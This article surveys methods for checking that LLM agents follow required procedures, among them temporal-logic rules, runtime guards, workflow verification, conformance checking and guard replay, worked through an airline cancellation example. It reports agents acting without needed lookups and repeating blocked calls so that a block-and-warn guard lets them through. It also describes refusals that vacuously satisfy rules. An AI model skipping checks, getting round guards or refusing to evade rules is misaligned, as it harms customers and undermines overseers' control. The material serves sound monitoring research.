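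Textbooks usually define these operators for infinite runs, but an agent's run ends, so `F notify` is false if the run finishes without a notice.

Both rules are templates, so a bank could reuse them by replacing `lookup` with an identity check and `cancel` with a transfer. Such templates come from DECLARE, a framework that Maja Pesic, Helen Schonenberg and Wil van der Aalst published in 2007. It describes a workflow by its constraints instead of as one fixed sequence. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) cites DECLARE as the direct motivation for its rule language for agents.

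### Running the faulty trace through an automaton

A program can turn the precedence rule into a finite automaton. It works like the automata that some tools use to mask tokens, except that its input is events instead of characters:

```text
                lookup
  NO LOOKUP -------------> LOOKED UP
      |
      | cancel
      v
  VIOLATED
```

The automaton starts in NO LOOKUP, and any event without an arrow leaves the state unchanged. No event leads out of LOOKED UP or VIOLATED.

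A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace event by event and reports whether a rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided. For the airline run in which the agent never looked up the booking, a monitor would report:

| Entry | Precedence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: messages | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4: `cancel_reservation` | Violated | Undecided, notice due |
| 5: result | Violated | Undecided, notice due |
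| 6: `send_notice` | Violated | Undecided, nothing due |
| 7: result, end of run | Violated | Satisfied |

In the complete run, the automaton has already reached LOOKED UP when the same call arrives, so the call is allowed.

### When a violation becomes certain

Once the agent has cancelled without a lookup, nothing it does later can satisfy the precedence rule. A monitor can therefore report the violation at the cancellation call. The software can also use a *guard*, which is code that tests the call before it runs and blocks it if it would break a rule.

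A violation of the response rule, by contrast, can't be confirmed until the run ends. Suppose the agent looks up the booking, gets a yes and cancels the flight, but has not yet sent the notice. It could still send one, so the verdict is undecided and a guard has no reason to block. The software could keep the run open until the agent sends the notice, or send the notice itself.

Elkoussy and Perez's language handles the two kinds of rule separately. Before each tool call, the software adds the proposed call to the trace and checks for a *bad prefix*, the start of a run that no continuation could make compliant. It checks rules without bad prefixes, such as the response rule, after the run ends.

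It isn't always obvious when a run is over, since a customer who closes the chat window may come back ten minutes later. The airline could instead set a deadline, such as requiring a notice within three tool calls of the cancellation. If none had been sent by the third call, the violation would be certain. But a tight deadline can penalise acceptable behaviour. If the notice had to be the next call, an agent that cancelled two flights and then sent both notices would break the rule.

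### Rules about particular bookings

The simple precedence rule doesn't check that the agent cancels the same booking it looked up. After one lookup, the automaton stays in LOOKED UP, so the agent could look up `K7QM2Z` and then cancel `K7QM2X` without breaking the rule. The rule has to require an earlier lookup of the booking being cancelled.

AgentLTL, the language that Elkoussy and Perez developed, can do this because its events are more detailed. It records each tool call with the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the trace. Rules can use *quantifiers*, which apply a condition to every item in a list taken from the trace:

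```text
for every booking code x in a cancellation call:
    CalledWith(get_reservation, {reservation_id: x})
```

If the agent cancels `K7QM2X` after looking up only `K7QM2Z`, the list contains `K7QM2X` and no lookup has that code, so the run fails. Standard JSON Schema cannot make this comparison. A similar predicate, `CalledWithResult`, can test what the lookup returned, to exclude lookups that ended in an error.

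`CalledWith` is true if the call occurs anywhere in the trace, so the rule above would accept a lookup made after the cancellation. `Before(get_reservation, cancel_reservation)` tests order, but it ignores the arguments and compares only the first call to each tool. To require that each booking be looked up before it is cancelled, a developer would have to write a custom predicate, which AgentLTL permits.

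`Before` is also false if either call is absent. Used alone, it would mark a run as faulty when the customer says no and the agent correctly cancels nothing, so the airline should apply it only to runs that contain a cancellation.

### Scoring a run

AgentLTL reports which rules a run broke and combines them in a score, C, for *procedural compliance*, the degree to which the run followed the prescribed steps. The score is separate from whether the result was right. Each rule has a weight:

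```text
C = 1 - (total weight of violated rules / total weight of all rules)
```

Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six layers so that different kinds of failure count separately. The table gives their weights, with one invented airline rule per layer, and applies the rules to the run without a lookup:

| Layer | Weight | Airline rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice of branch | 2.0 | Call the cancellation tool and not the rebooking tool | Pass |
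| 2. Arguments given in the request | 1.5 | Cancel `K7QM2X` | Pass |
| 3. Order of the whole sequence | 4.0 | Lookup, cancellation, notice | Fail |
| 4. Order of a pair of calls | 3.0 | Lookup before cancellation | Fail |
| 5. Number of calls | 3.0 | Exactly one lookup | Fail |
| 6. Exact arguments, including computed values | 1.0 | Cancel with a refund of 180 | Pass |

The weights add up to 14.5, and the three violated rules have a total weight of 10:

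```text
C = 1 - (4.0 + 3.0 + 3.0) / 14.5 = 0.31
```

The one skipped lookup counts three times. If the agent had done every step but refunded 1,800 dollars instead of 180, only the last rule would fail, and C would be 0.93, a nearly perfect score for a costly error. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments a low weight because their test tasks are chains of calculations, in which one early arithmetic error makes many later arguments wrong. An airline would need weights that reflect what each error costs, or a separate limit for errors it can't accept.

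The rule on the number of calls is also too strict. If the customer misread her booking code and the agent looked it up twice, C would fall to 0.79 even though the agent followed the procedure. Requiring at least one lookup would avoid this.

### What happened when guards enforced the rules

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, such as processing every item in a list or repeating a step until a total reaches a target. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so a model could not guess the procedure from the names. The correct runs had between 2 and 50 tool calls. A program derived the rules for each task from that task's correct run.

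Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings:

- With no guard, the software only scored the finished run.
- With *block-and-warn*, a guard blocked any call that broke a rule and sent the model a warning. If the model immediately repeated exactly the same call, the guard let it through.
- With *soft-block*, the guard blocked calls in the same way but ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

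| Model | Compliance: no guard | Compliance: block-and-warn | Compliance: soft-block | Correct answers: no guard | Correct answers: block-and-warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% |
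| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Soft-block gave the lowest of the three scores for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.6 (four models according to the paper's text, but three according to its scores). Steps left undone when a run ends early count as violations.

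Better compliance often came with fewer correct answers. Block-and-warn raised the average share of correct answers by about two percentage points, but only Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash improved, while the other five models got fewer answers right. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rose from 0.735 to 0.823, but its share of correct answers fell from 94.4% to 71.1%. The rules for each task came from one correct run, so the guard may have blocked other ways of reaching the same answer. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that they cannot yet explain when enforcement helps or hurts.

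The models rarely repeated a blocked call. They did so most often under the rules on arguments given in the request, about 4% of the time. That would still be too often for an airline, because block-and-warn lets a repeated call through, and an agent could cancel a flight that no one had looked up. Irreversible actions need a guard that keeps blocking the call when the agent repeats it.

Without a guard, every model scored lowest on the layer that checks the order of the whole sequence, with pass rates of 11% to 69%, compared with 86% to 98% for the number of calls. In MANTRA, agents failed far more checks through missing calls than through wrong order. The results differ partly because AgentLTL's sequence rule fails if even one of up to 50 calls is missing, so an omission can count as an ordering failure. Elkoussy and Perez also observed models making calls in parallel when the procedure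 required one after another. For the airline, this would be as bad as skipping the lookup, because an agent that sends the lookup and the cancellation together can't have read the booking before cancelling it.

### Training a model on the score

C can take any value from 0 to 1, so it can also be used in training to reward a model for following part of a procedure. Elkoussy and Perez trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 300 short tasks. Half the reward came from C, a quarter from the answer and a quarter from how closely the run matched the correct one.

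| Test tasks | Correct answers: before | Correct answers: after | Compliance: before | Compliance: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of procedure not used in training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Familiar procedures with new tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| The full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

The gains on new procedures and new tool names suggest that the model learned something more general than the training sequences. It also stopped making large numbers of useless calls, and its average number of tool calls on the full benchmark fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from C, because the other two parts of the reward changed at the same time. After training, the model still answered none of the benchmark tasks that combine nested loops with branches.

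### Rules that a refusal satisfies

A rule of the form "if the agent does X, it must also do Y" holds whenever the agent does not do X. Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction. An airline agent that refuses every request would never break the precedence or response rule.

Elkoussy and Perez encountered this in a separate experiment, where three models had to find where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. The rule was that every file, function or identifier in the answer had to appear in something the model had read. "I don't know" contains none of these, so it satisfies the rule. When a stricter prompt told the models to refuse if they lacked evidence, refusals made up 71.4% of the answers that satisfied the rule for Gemma 4 31B and 91.7% for Qwen3.5 397B. The share of answers that were both correct and supported by the trace stayed below 5% for all three models.

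The airline could add a rule that requires action:

```text
G (yes -> F cancel)
```

This is harder to check than the other two rules because AgentLTL's trace contains only tool calls, and the customer's yes is a message. A confirmation button could record the yes as an event. The airline could also have a model classify the reply, but a misclassified reply would make the verdict wrong.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

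Some agents follow a workflow graph, in which each node is a step and the edges show which steps can come next. Developers can check such a graph against a rule without running the agent. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does this for graphs from four popular agent frameworks.

Suppose the airline's graph has these edges, including a shortcut that a developer added for returning customers:

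```text
start  -> sort
sort   -> lookup, or straight to ask for a returning customer
lookup -> ask
ask    -> cancel, or end if the answer is no
cancel -> notify
notify -> end
```

The program combines the graph with the rule's automaton. It starts with the pair (start, NO LOOKUP), follows every edge, and updates the automaton's state at each node. With seven nodes and three states, there are at most 21 pairs to explore. The `ask` node is reachable in two states, LOOKED UP through the normal route and NO LOOKUP through the shortcut. From the second pair, the search finds a violation and reports the path:

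```text
(start, NO LOOKUP) -> (sort, NO LOOKUP) -> (ask, NO LOOKUP)
                   -> (cancel, VIOLATED)
```

Testing the agent would reveal this only if a tester happened to pose as a returning customer. The search covers every path in the graph, but it can also report paths that never occur in practice, since it ignores the conditions on the edges. It is little use for an agent that may call any tool at any time, because every tool in that agent's graph is reachable from the start, so the search always finds a way to cancel without a lookup.

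A second check in Agentproof tests whether a person must approve a sensitive action. It removes every human step from the graph and searches for a path that still reaches the action. The airline's graph passes, because removing `ask` cuts off `cancel`. But for one of the four frameworks, Agentproof recognises a human step only if its name contains "human", so the airline would have to rename `ask`.

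Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural faults, such as dead ends, in five workflows and found that ten had no human step. These figures indicate what the program can detect, not how common the faults are in real systems.

Agentproof's version of the response rule is also weaker than the airline's. As Xavier and colleagues define it, `cancel -> F notify` is violated only if a second cancellation occurs before a notice, so a run with one cancellation and no notice passes. The airline would need a rule with a deadline, which Agentproof supports.

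### Steps that need information no one has produced

A check before the run can also use the information that passes between steps. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a list of conditions that must hold before it starts and a list that should hold after it finishes. A program written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, then tests whether the earlier steps establish everything each step needs.

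In one example, a workflow answers questions about a research paper. One step collects evidence and returns a field called `snippets`, in which each item has a text and a source. The step that writes the answer expects a summary and a field called `passages`, which contains quotations and page numbers. The evidence step's output is valid against its own schema, but the check fails because no earlier step produces `passages` or the summary.

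The airline could use the same idea to detect a missing lookup. If the cancellation step requires a refund amount and only the lookup produces one, a workflow without the lookup fails. The condition must specify that the amount comes from the booking. In the faulty run, the customer had said she expected 180 dollars, which would have satisfied a condition that only required an amount.

The proof assumes that each model step does what its instructions require. It can show that the plan includes a lookup, but not that the agent will carry it out. Wang and colleagues therefore check the trace separately after the run, partly with a language model.

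They also tested whether passing the check predicts better results. On 50 hard programming problems, five models solved an average of 58.3% with three workflows that passed and 43.5% with three that failed. With so few workflows, the difference could have other causes. In a stronger test, they repaired one failing workflow by giving its steps access to the earlier conversation, which the check had found they lacked. GPT-5.2's success rate with that workflow rose from 52% to 62%, and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%.

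### Agents with different histories

When several agents work at the same time, one may have to make a decision without knowing about an event that has already happened. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) proposes rules that use only the events the deciding agent could have learned about.

In Bollig's example, one agent tests a code change and another decides whether to merge it. The testing agent reports a pass, then finds a failure and sends a second message. The merging agent decides to merge before that message arrives. In a central log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so a rule applied to the log would block the merge. Bollig's rule allows it because the merging agent had received only the report of a pass.

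The testing part of the rule has two conditions:

1. The latest test event that the merging agent has learned of concerns the same version of the code as the proposed merge.
2. That version has passed, and the merging agent has not learned of a later failure or a new round of tests.

To evaluate the rule, each agent counts the events it has learned of from every other agent, whether directly or indirectly. It attaches these counts to its messages, along with the latest values that the rules need. If the testing agent has recorded five events but the merging agent has learned of only four, the rule uses the fourth. Bollig proves that the value each agent computes matches the formal meaning of the rule.

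Checking against a central log can also pass runs that should fail. Suppose one airline agent looks up bookings and another cancels them. If the second agent cancels a booking after the lookup is logged but before receiving its result, the precedence rule is satisfied even though that agent had no information about the booking. Under Bollig's approach, the lookup would count only once information about it had reached the second agent.

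Bollig's rule fairly tests whether an agent acted properly on what it knew, but it does not keep the faulty code out. To keep it out, the workflow would have to make the merging agent wait until the testing agent finishes.

### Who writes the rules

A program derived AgentLTL's test rules from correct runs, but an airline would have to write its own rules. Elkoussy and Perez expect experts in each field to write these rules and did not study how often the experts would make mistakes.

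Language models can help write these rules. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model wrote the conditions for each step, and the researchers reviewed all 1,460 conditions in 12 workflows. They found 36 errors (2.5%), and in 34 of them the condition allowed too much. Correcting the errors did not change whether any workflow passed. However, the model took the conditions from the workflow's own instructions, so if those leave out a step that the organisation requires, the conditions are likely to leave it out too.

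People also write rules that do not mean what they intend. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies to test Agentproof, including one called "Deploy approval":

```text
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

This rule requires approval after deployment, not before, so a team that deployed first and asked for approval later would satisfy it. The precedence rule would be the right template, but Agentproof's language has no direct way to write it, because it allows "not" only in rules that ban something completely. Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 policies fit their language, but acknowledge that they were unlikely to propose any that did not.

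Rules that are too strict tend to get noticed because they block good runs and customers complain, but a missing rule produces no such signal. If the airline left the three lookup rules out of its scoring table, the remaining rules would have a total weight of 4.5. The faulty run would satisfy all of them, and its score would rise from 0.31 to 1.00.

The airline can look for missing rules by taking a complete trace, deleting one required step at a time, and testing whether any rule fails:

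| Step deleted from the complete run | Precedence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup | Violated | Satisfied |
| The question and the customer's yes | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The notice | Satisfied | Violated |

Neither rule detects the missing yes, so the airline needs a third, `(not cancel) W yes`. This test works only for steps someone remembered to include in the complete trace. Comparing two separately written versions of the procedure, as Anand and colleagues did for MANTRA, could expose a step that one version left out, but not one missing from both.

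## Comparing a finished run with the steps it should contain

Separate rules miss a skipped step if nobody wrote a rule for it. The airline could instead describe the whole cancellation procedure once, in a *process model*, and compare every finished run with it. The author has to describe only how a cancellation should go, and the comparison shows any departure from it.

Researchers call this comparison *conformance checking*. It is part of *process mining*, the analysis of the records business software keeps of each case it handles. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main techniques. Rule checking tests a trace against separate rules, much as AgentLTL does. *Token replay* moves markers through a diagram of the process while reading the trace, and adds a marker wherever a required step is absent. *Alignment*, the current state of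 the art, finds the permitted run closest to the trace.

### Aligning a trace with the procedure

An *alignment* is the cheapest matching of a trace to a permitted run of a process model, with missing and extra steps marked. It consists of three kinds of move:

- In a *synchronous move*, the trace and the model take the same step.
- In a *log move*, the trace contains a step that the model does not permit at that point.
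- In a *model move*, the model requires a step that the trace lacks.

Suppose the airline's model requires a lookup, a yes, a cancellation and a notice, in that order, and a confirmation button records the yes as an event. The run without the lookup has this alignment, where `>>` marks a missing counterpart:

```text
trace:   >>       yes           cancel        notify
model:   lookup   yes           cancel        notify
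move:    model    synchronous   synchronous   synchronous
```

Synchronous moves are free. If every other move costs 1, this alignment costs 1. *Fitness* turns the cost into a score between 0 and 1:

```text
fitness = 1 - (cost of the cheapest alignment / cost of the worst case)
```

The worst-case alignment matches no steps, so it needs three log moves to remove the steps in the trace and four model moves to insert the steps in the model, for a total of 7. The fitness is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

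To find the best alignment, a program tracks one position in the trace and one in the model. It searches for the path from the start of both to the end of both that has the lowest total penalty. This trace has four possible positions (before the first step and after each of the three), and the model has five, so there are only 20 pairs to explore. The standard algorithm, A*, saves time by estimating the remaining penalty from each pair and trying the most promising pairs first.

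*A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (Rodríguez-Flores, Armas-Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for comparing an encrypted trace with an encrypted model, so that neither owner has to reveal theirs. The method currently supports synchronous and log moves but not model moves, so it can report an extra step but cannot mark an omitted one.

### Equal scores for unequal faults

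With unit costs, the same four-step model gives these scores:

| Run | Moves that cost 1 | Worst case | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 8 | 1.00 |
| No lookup | One model move | 7 | 0.86 |
| No yes from the customer | One model move | 7 | 0.86 |
| No notice | One model move | 7 | 0.86 |
| Two lookups of the same booking | One log move | 9 | 0.89 |
| Notice sent before the cancellation | One log move, one model move | 8 | 0.75 |
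| Nothing done | Four model moves | 4 | 0 |

An agent that does nothing scores 0 here, although it would satisfy both the precedence rule and the response rule. The other scores are less sensible. Cancelling a flight without the customer's agreement is much worse than failing to email them about the cancellation, yet both runs score 0.86. Sending the notice slightly too early scores lower than never sending it, because the alignment counts the misplaced notice as both an extra step and a missing step.

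The costs therefore have to reflect the consequences. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, note that removing some activities may be harmless while removing others could have a dramatic effect, so the cost of a move can depend on the activity. Suppose the airline charges 5 for a missing lookup, yes or cancellation, and 1 for a missing notice or any extra step. The worst case for a three-step trace is then 3 + 16 = 19:

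```text
no lookup:   1 - 5/19 = 0.74
no notice:   1 - 1/19 = 0.95
```

The fitness of a whole log is the average over its traces, so it can be high even when some runs have serious faults. If each deviation counts as 1, a log of 1,000 runs of which 50 lack the lookup would score 0.993. A count of how often each step is missing would be more useful to the airline than this average.

Most conformance checking focuses on the order of steps, although researchers have extended it to data and to who performs each step. An alignment that compares only step names would miss a lookup of the wrong booking, so the airline would have to require the booking code to match too.

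### Branches and equivalent steps

The four-step model is wrong for a customer who answers no. After the lookup, the airline needs to add one branch for a yes, followed by a cancellation and a notice, and another for a no, which ends the run. The alignment program then picks the branch that matches the run more closely.

Costs that reflect consequences can make it pick the wrong one. Take a run with a lookup, a cancellation and a notice, but no answer from the customer. With the weighted costs above, and a cost of 1 for a missing no, the two explanations are:

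```text
yes branch:  insert yes                               cost 5
no branch:   insert no, remove cancel, remove notify  cost 3
```

With the weights applied, the alignment with the lowest total would show that the customer refused and the agent cancelled her flight anyway. If each mismatch counts as 1 instead, the yes branch totals 1 and the no branch 3, so the reported error would be that her yes is missing. It may be better to find the alignment by counting each mismatch as 1 and apply the weights to its moves afterwards.

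Unit costs can also leave two explanations tied. If the trace contains only a lookup and a notice, either the yes and the cancellation are missing, or the no is missing and the notice is extra. Both explanations require two changes. *Stochastic Alignments* (2025) describes a way to weigh the number of changes against how often each permitted path occurs. In one example, an auditor examines a travel permit that seems closest to a path with a probability of only 0.32%. After weighing closeness against likelihood, the auditor concludes that two administration approvals are missing.

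The model in that example was built from past travel permits. If staff had often skipped an approval, the likely paths would have skipped it too. Even if 95% of the airline's customers say yes, this customer may not have. Checking whether her flight is still booked would give better evidence.

The procedure may also depend on what the customer asked for. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) first work out which obligations apply to a request, then check the run against only those. When they supplied correct graphs of the expected and observed steps, the program found and located every fault they had inserted. That result is close to guaranteed, because the hard part is producing the graphs. When a language model extracted the graphs, the method kept much of its accuracy, but the results were sensitive to calibration.

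Matching also gets harder when several actions can fulfil the same requirement. A smartphone agent might open a shop's page through a search or a saved link, and the action names in the log would differ. *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, uses a language model to match the logged actions to the steps of a reference graph. On 100 traces, the model's matches agreed with human annotators' matches 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86.

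### How hard the search can get

Twenty pairs of positions are quick to search, but procedures whose steps can happen in any order are much harder. Ten such steps have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of completed steps, and 30 have about a billion. This growth is called *state explosion*.

Schwanen and van der Aalst prove how hard the problem is for different kinds of process model. Many of these models are *Petri nets*, diagrams in which tokens mark how far each part of the process has got. A *process tree* represents a procedure as nested blocks for sequence, choice, repetition and parallel work.

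| Process model | Difficulty of finding the cheapest alignment |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, with choices and loops | Polynomial |
| Process tree in which each step name occurs once | Polynomial |
| Process tree in general | NP-complete |
| Model without loops, but with parallel steps | NP-complete |
| Petri net with at most one token in each place | PSPACE-complete |

*Polynomial* time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For *NP-complete* problems, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and *PSPACE-complete* problems are at least as hard. Process mining commonly requires that the process can always finish properly, but this does not make the last case easier.

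These are worst cases, and the airline's procedure falls into the first row even with its branch. Difficulty would matter in practice if many agents worked on one case at once. Rehse and colleagues say that few organisations use conformance checking, partly because it takes a lot of computation and needs a process model, which many of them do not have.

### Steps that happened but left no record

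A model move proves only that the trace lacks a step. If the logging software failed while the agent was looking up the booking, the alignment would show a model move for the lookup even though the agent did it.

According to *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (2020), analysts usually deal with faulty records by removing the affected traces, if there are few enough, and checking the rest. This does not work well for omissions, because a run whose lookup record was lost looks the same as a run that skipped the lookup. An analyst who removed every trace without a lookup would also remove the runs that skipped it.

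Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016), in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, keep such traces and give them a separate verdict. Their method uses *abduction*, reasoning from what someone observed to assumptions that would explain it. A trace has *strong compliance* if it follows the procedure as recorded, and *conditional compliance* if it does so only on the assumption that certain events happened without being recorded. Applied to the airline, the verdicts would be:

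| Trace | Can a lookup go unrecorded? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps | Either | Strong compliance |
| No lookup | Yes | Conditional compliance, if the lookup took place |
| No lookup | No | Violation |

Someone has to decide which steps can go unrecorded, because if all of them could, even an empty trace would be conditionally compliant. The airline can usually confirm whether a tool call happened by checking the reservation system's own query log, but a customer's yes over the phone might not have been recorded anywhere.

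### Compiling a written policy into guards

Many organisations have a policy document but no process model. In benchmarks such as τ-bench, nothing besides this document enforces the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools that change the database run any call with well-formed arguments, even if the policy forbids it.

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, developed a system at IBM Research, now known as ToolGuard, that turns such a document into code. It works in two phases:

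1. Before the agent goes into service, a language model assigns each policy rule to the tools it restricts and writes a guard in Python for each of those tools.
2. During a run, each guard checks the calls to its tool. After a block, the agent has to revise its plan.

For the airline, a simplified guard might be:

```text
before cancel_reservation(reservation_id, refund_usd):
    booking = get_reservation(reservation_id)
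    if booking.owner is not this customer:    block
    if booking.refund_due is not refund_usd:  block
    otherwise:                                allow
```

A language model also writes examples of compliant and forbidden calls, and software tests each guard on them and revises the code until the tests pass. Zwerdling and colleagues scored the resulting guards on 61 additional tests written by hand. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a rival system based on formal verification, argues that this process checks a guard only on the cases the generated tests cover. If the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking and every test booking is an hour or a week old, a guard that allows 48 hours would pass.

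Two papers disagree about whether ToolGuard's guards can read the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that they have no access to the chat history, which would prevent them from checking whether the customer said yes. *PolicyGuide* (2026) lists ToolGuard among the systems that can use the conversation. Either way, a guard acts only once the agent proposes a call to the guarded tool, according to *PolicyGuide*. If the agent cancels the flight and never tries to send the notice, no guard runs.

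The guard above fetches the booking itself, so it has the same limit as a domain check. It would stop a wrong refund, but it would not detect the skipped lookup in the faulty airline run. The customer's details happened to be right in that run, so the guard would allow the cancellation.

### Replaying the guards on a finished run

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, found a way to use the same guards to detect skipped lookups. If a guard has to read a booking to decide whether a cancellation is allowed, the agent should have read it too. Their program works through a finished run as follows:

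1. Find each call that changed the system's state, such as a cancellation.
2. Run the guard for that tool with the same arguments.
3. Whenever the guard makes a read-only call, note which facts it reads.
4. Search the part of the trace before the state-changing call for any call that supplied those facts.
5. If there is none, mark the state-changing call as uninformed.

A run with an uninformed call and the right final outcome is a *near-miss*, or *latent failure*. In the faulty airline run, the guard calls `get_reservation` for `K7QM2X`, but the trace contains only messages before the cancellation, so the program reports a near-miss.

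In the search, only the results of earlier tool calls count as evidence, not the customer's statements. Rabinovich and colleagues give the example of a clinic that offers discounts to some members. A customer asks for an appointment, gives her customer number and mentions that she is a Gold member. Nearly all the agents they tried calculated the price without looking up her membership. The price is correct if she is telling the truth, but a customer who falsely claimed to be a member would also get the discount.

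The fourth step allows for equivalent lookups, which matching by name would miss. An agent can learn whether a flight has seats for sale from `get_flight_status` or from a search that lists all flights on the route. Rabinovich and colleagues tried two ways of recognising such alternatives. In one, a language model reads the earlier tool results each time. In the other, a language model writes search code in advance, which a person can inspect and correct before use.

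To compare them, one of the researchers annotated about 400 runs by hand, half from Claude Sonnet 4 and half from Kimi K2.5. Each agent had near-misses in 7% of its runs, or about 14 out of 200. In the table, *precision* is the share of reported near-misses that were real, and *recall* is the share of real near-misses that the search found.

| Search method | Model used for the search | Claude's runs: precision | Claude's runs: recall | Kimi's runs: precision | Kimi's runs: recall |
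|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written in advance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code written in advance | GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Model reads the results | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Model reads the results | GPT-5.1-Codex | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Claude's code made no errors, but most of the near-misses that GPT-5.1-Codex's code reported were false, because it failed to find lookups that were in the trace. The results therefore show that one program worked well on these runs, not that code is generally better than a model reading the trace.

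The program's perfect score is less certain than it looks because it is based on only about 28 real near-misses. A method that misses one in ten would still find all 28 about 5% of the time. Rabinovich and colleagues also chose the program because of its performance on these runs, and a single person decided which answers were right.

### How many successful runs were lucky

Rabinovich and colleagues then used Claude's code on six agents. Each agent made four attempts at each of 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench.

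| Agent | Runs with a state-changing call (of 200) | Near-misses as a share of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 144 | 8.4% |

In 8% to 17% of the runs with a state-changing call, the agent reached the right outcome without the information it needed. These percentages understate the share of successes that were lucky, because the runs in the middle column include failures. Qwen's low rate is the clearest case. It failed 61% of its 200 runs, which leaves about 78 successes, and about 12 of those, or at least 15%, were near-misses.

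Agents most often skipped checks when they changed the flights in a booking. They most often missed the `get_flight_status` lookup, which they needed because the policy allows bookings only on flights marked "available". The benchmark originally lacked this tool, and Rabinovich and colleagues added it so that agents could obtain every required fact. Agents also failed to check which payment methods a customer had on file. Instead, they used the one recorded in the original booking, which might no longer have been valid.

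These rates are well below those from Procedure-Aware Evaluation, but the two methods count different things. Near-Miss counts only cases where the agent made a change without first getting the information it needed. It leaves out misstatements to the customer and rules about asking for confirmation. In the airline example, it would detect the missing lookup but not the customer's missing confirmation. It also wouldn't detect a missing notice, because the notice comes after the cancellation and a guard lists only what the agent should have known beforehand. An alignment covers all three steps, but someone has to write a model of the process first.

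Mistakes in the guards also carry over into the method's results. If ToolGuard misses a rule in the policy, the replay reads no facts for that rule and the run looks fully informed. Rabinovich and colleagues tested the method on only one benchmark, and most of the agents they tested are now old, so the rates may differ for other tasks and current models.

### Checking procedures that a model writes

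A program can also compare instructions written by a language model with a plan before anyone follows them. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that writes experimental procedures. A model first extracts a plan from published sources and gives each step an identifier. It then writes the text step by step, and a program assembles the pieces by identifier.

A separate component, called Critic, compares the text with the plan by fixed rules, without a language model. It looks for missing, repeated, unknown and reordered steps, and also checks that branches, numbers and citations agree. With the airline's procedure, the comparison of steps could look like this:

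```text
plan:  S1 lookup, S2 ask, S3 cancel, S4 notify
text:  S1, S3, S2, S2, S7

missing:    S4
repeated:   S2
unknown:    S7
reordered:  S3 comes before S2
```

Identifiers make the comparison easy because the program does not have to recognise that "find the booking" and "retrieve the reservation" mean the same thing. But they only show that the text has a passage for each step, not that the passage describes the step correctly. If the model leaves a step out of the plan, the text will lack it too, and Critic will find no difference. Qiu and colleagues require a person to approve each procedure before use.

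They also measured how well models translate written steps into commands for machines. Part of the score compares the required operations with the commands:

```text
2 x matched / (2 x matched + missing + unjustified extra)
```

For the airline run without the lookup, this is 6/7, or 0.86, the same as its fitness. With unit costs and a single permitted sequence, the two formulas give the same result as long as the steps are in the right order. Two models were better at including an operation than at filling in its details. On 119 selected steps, they averaged 94 and 93 out of 100 on this measure, but 83 and 72 for correctly entering the known details, such as quantities.

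Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, address the case where the procedure itself may be faulty and there is no correct plan to compare it with. Their system runs a loop before it turns a procedure into commands:

1. A language model looks for faults and proposes a version with as few changes as possible.
2. A validator compares the proposal with the original. It tests whether the repair removes the fault, leaves the rest intact and keeps the steps consistent with one another.
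3. If the proposal fails, the original, the proposal and the reasons for the failure go back to the model.
4. After 12 unsuccessful rounds, the system marks the procedure as unresolved and does not automate it.

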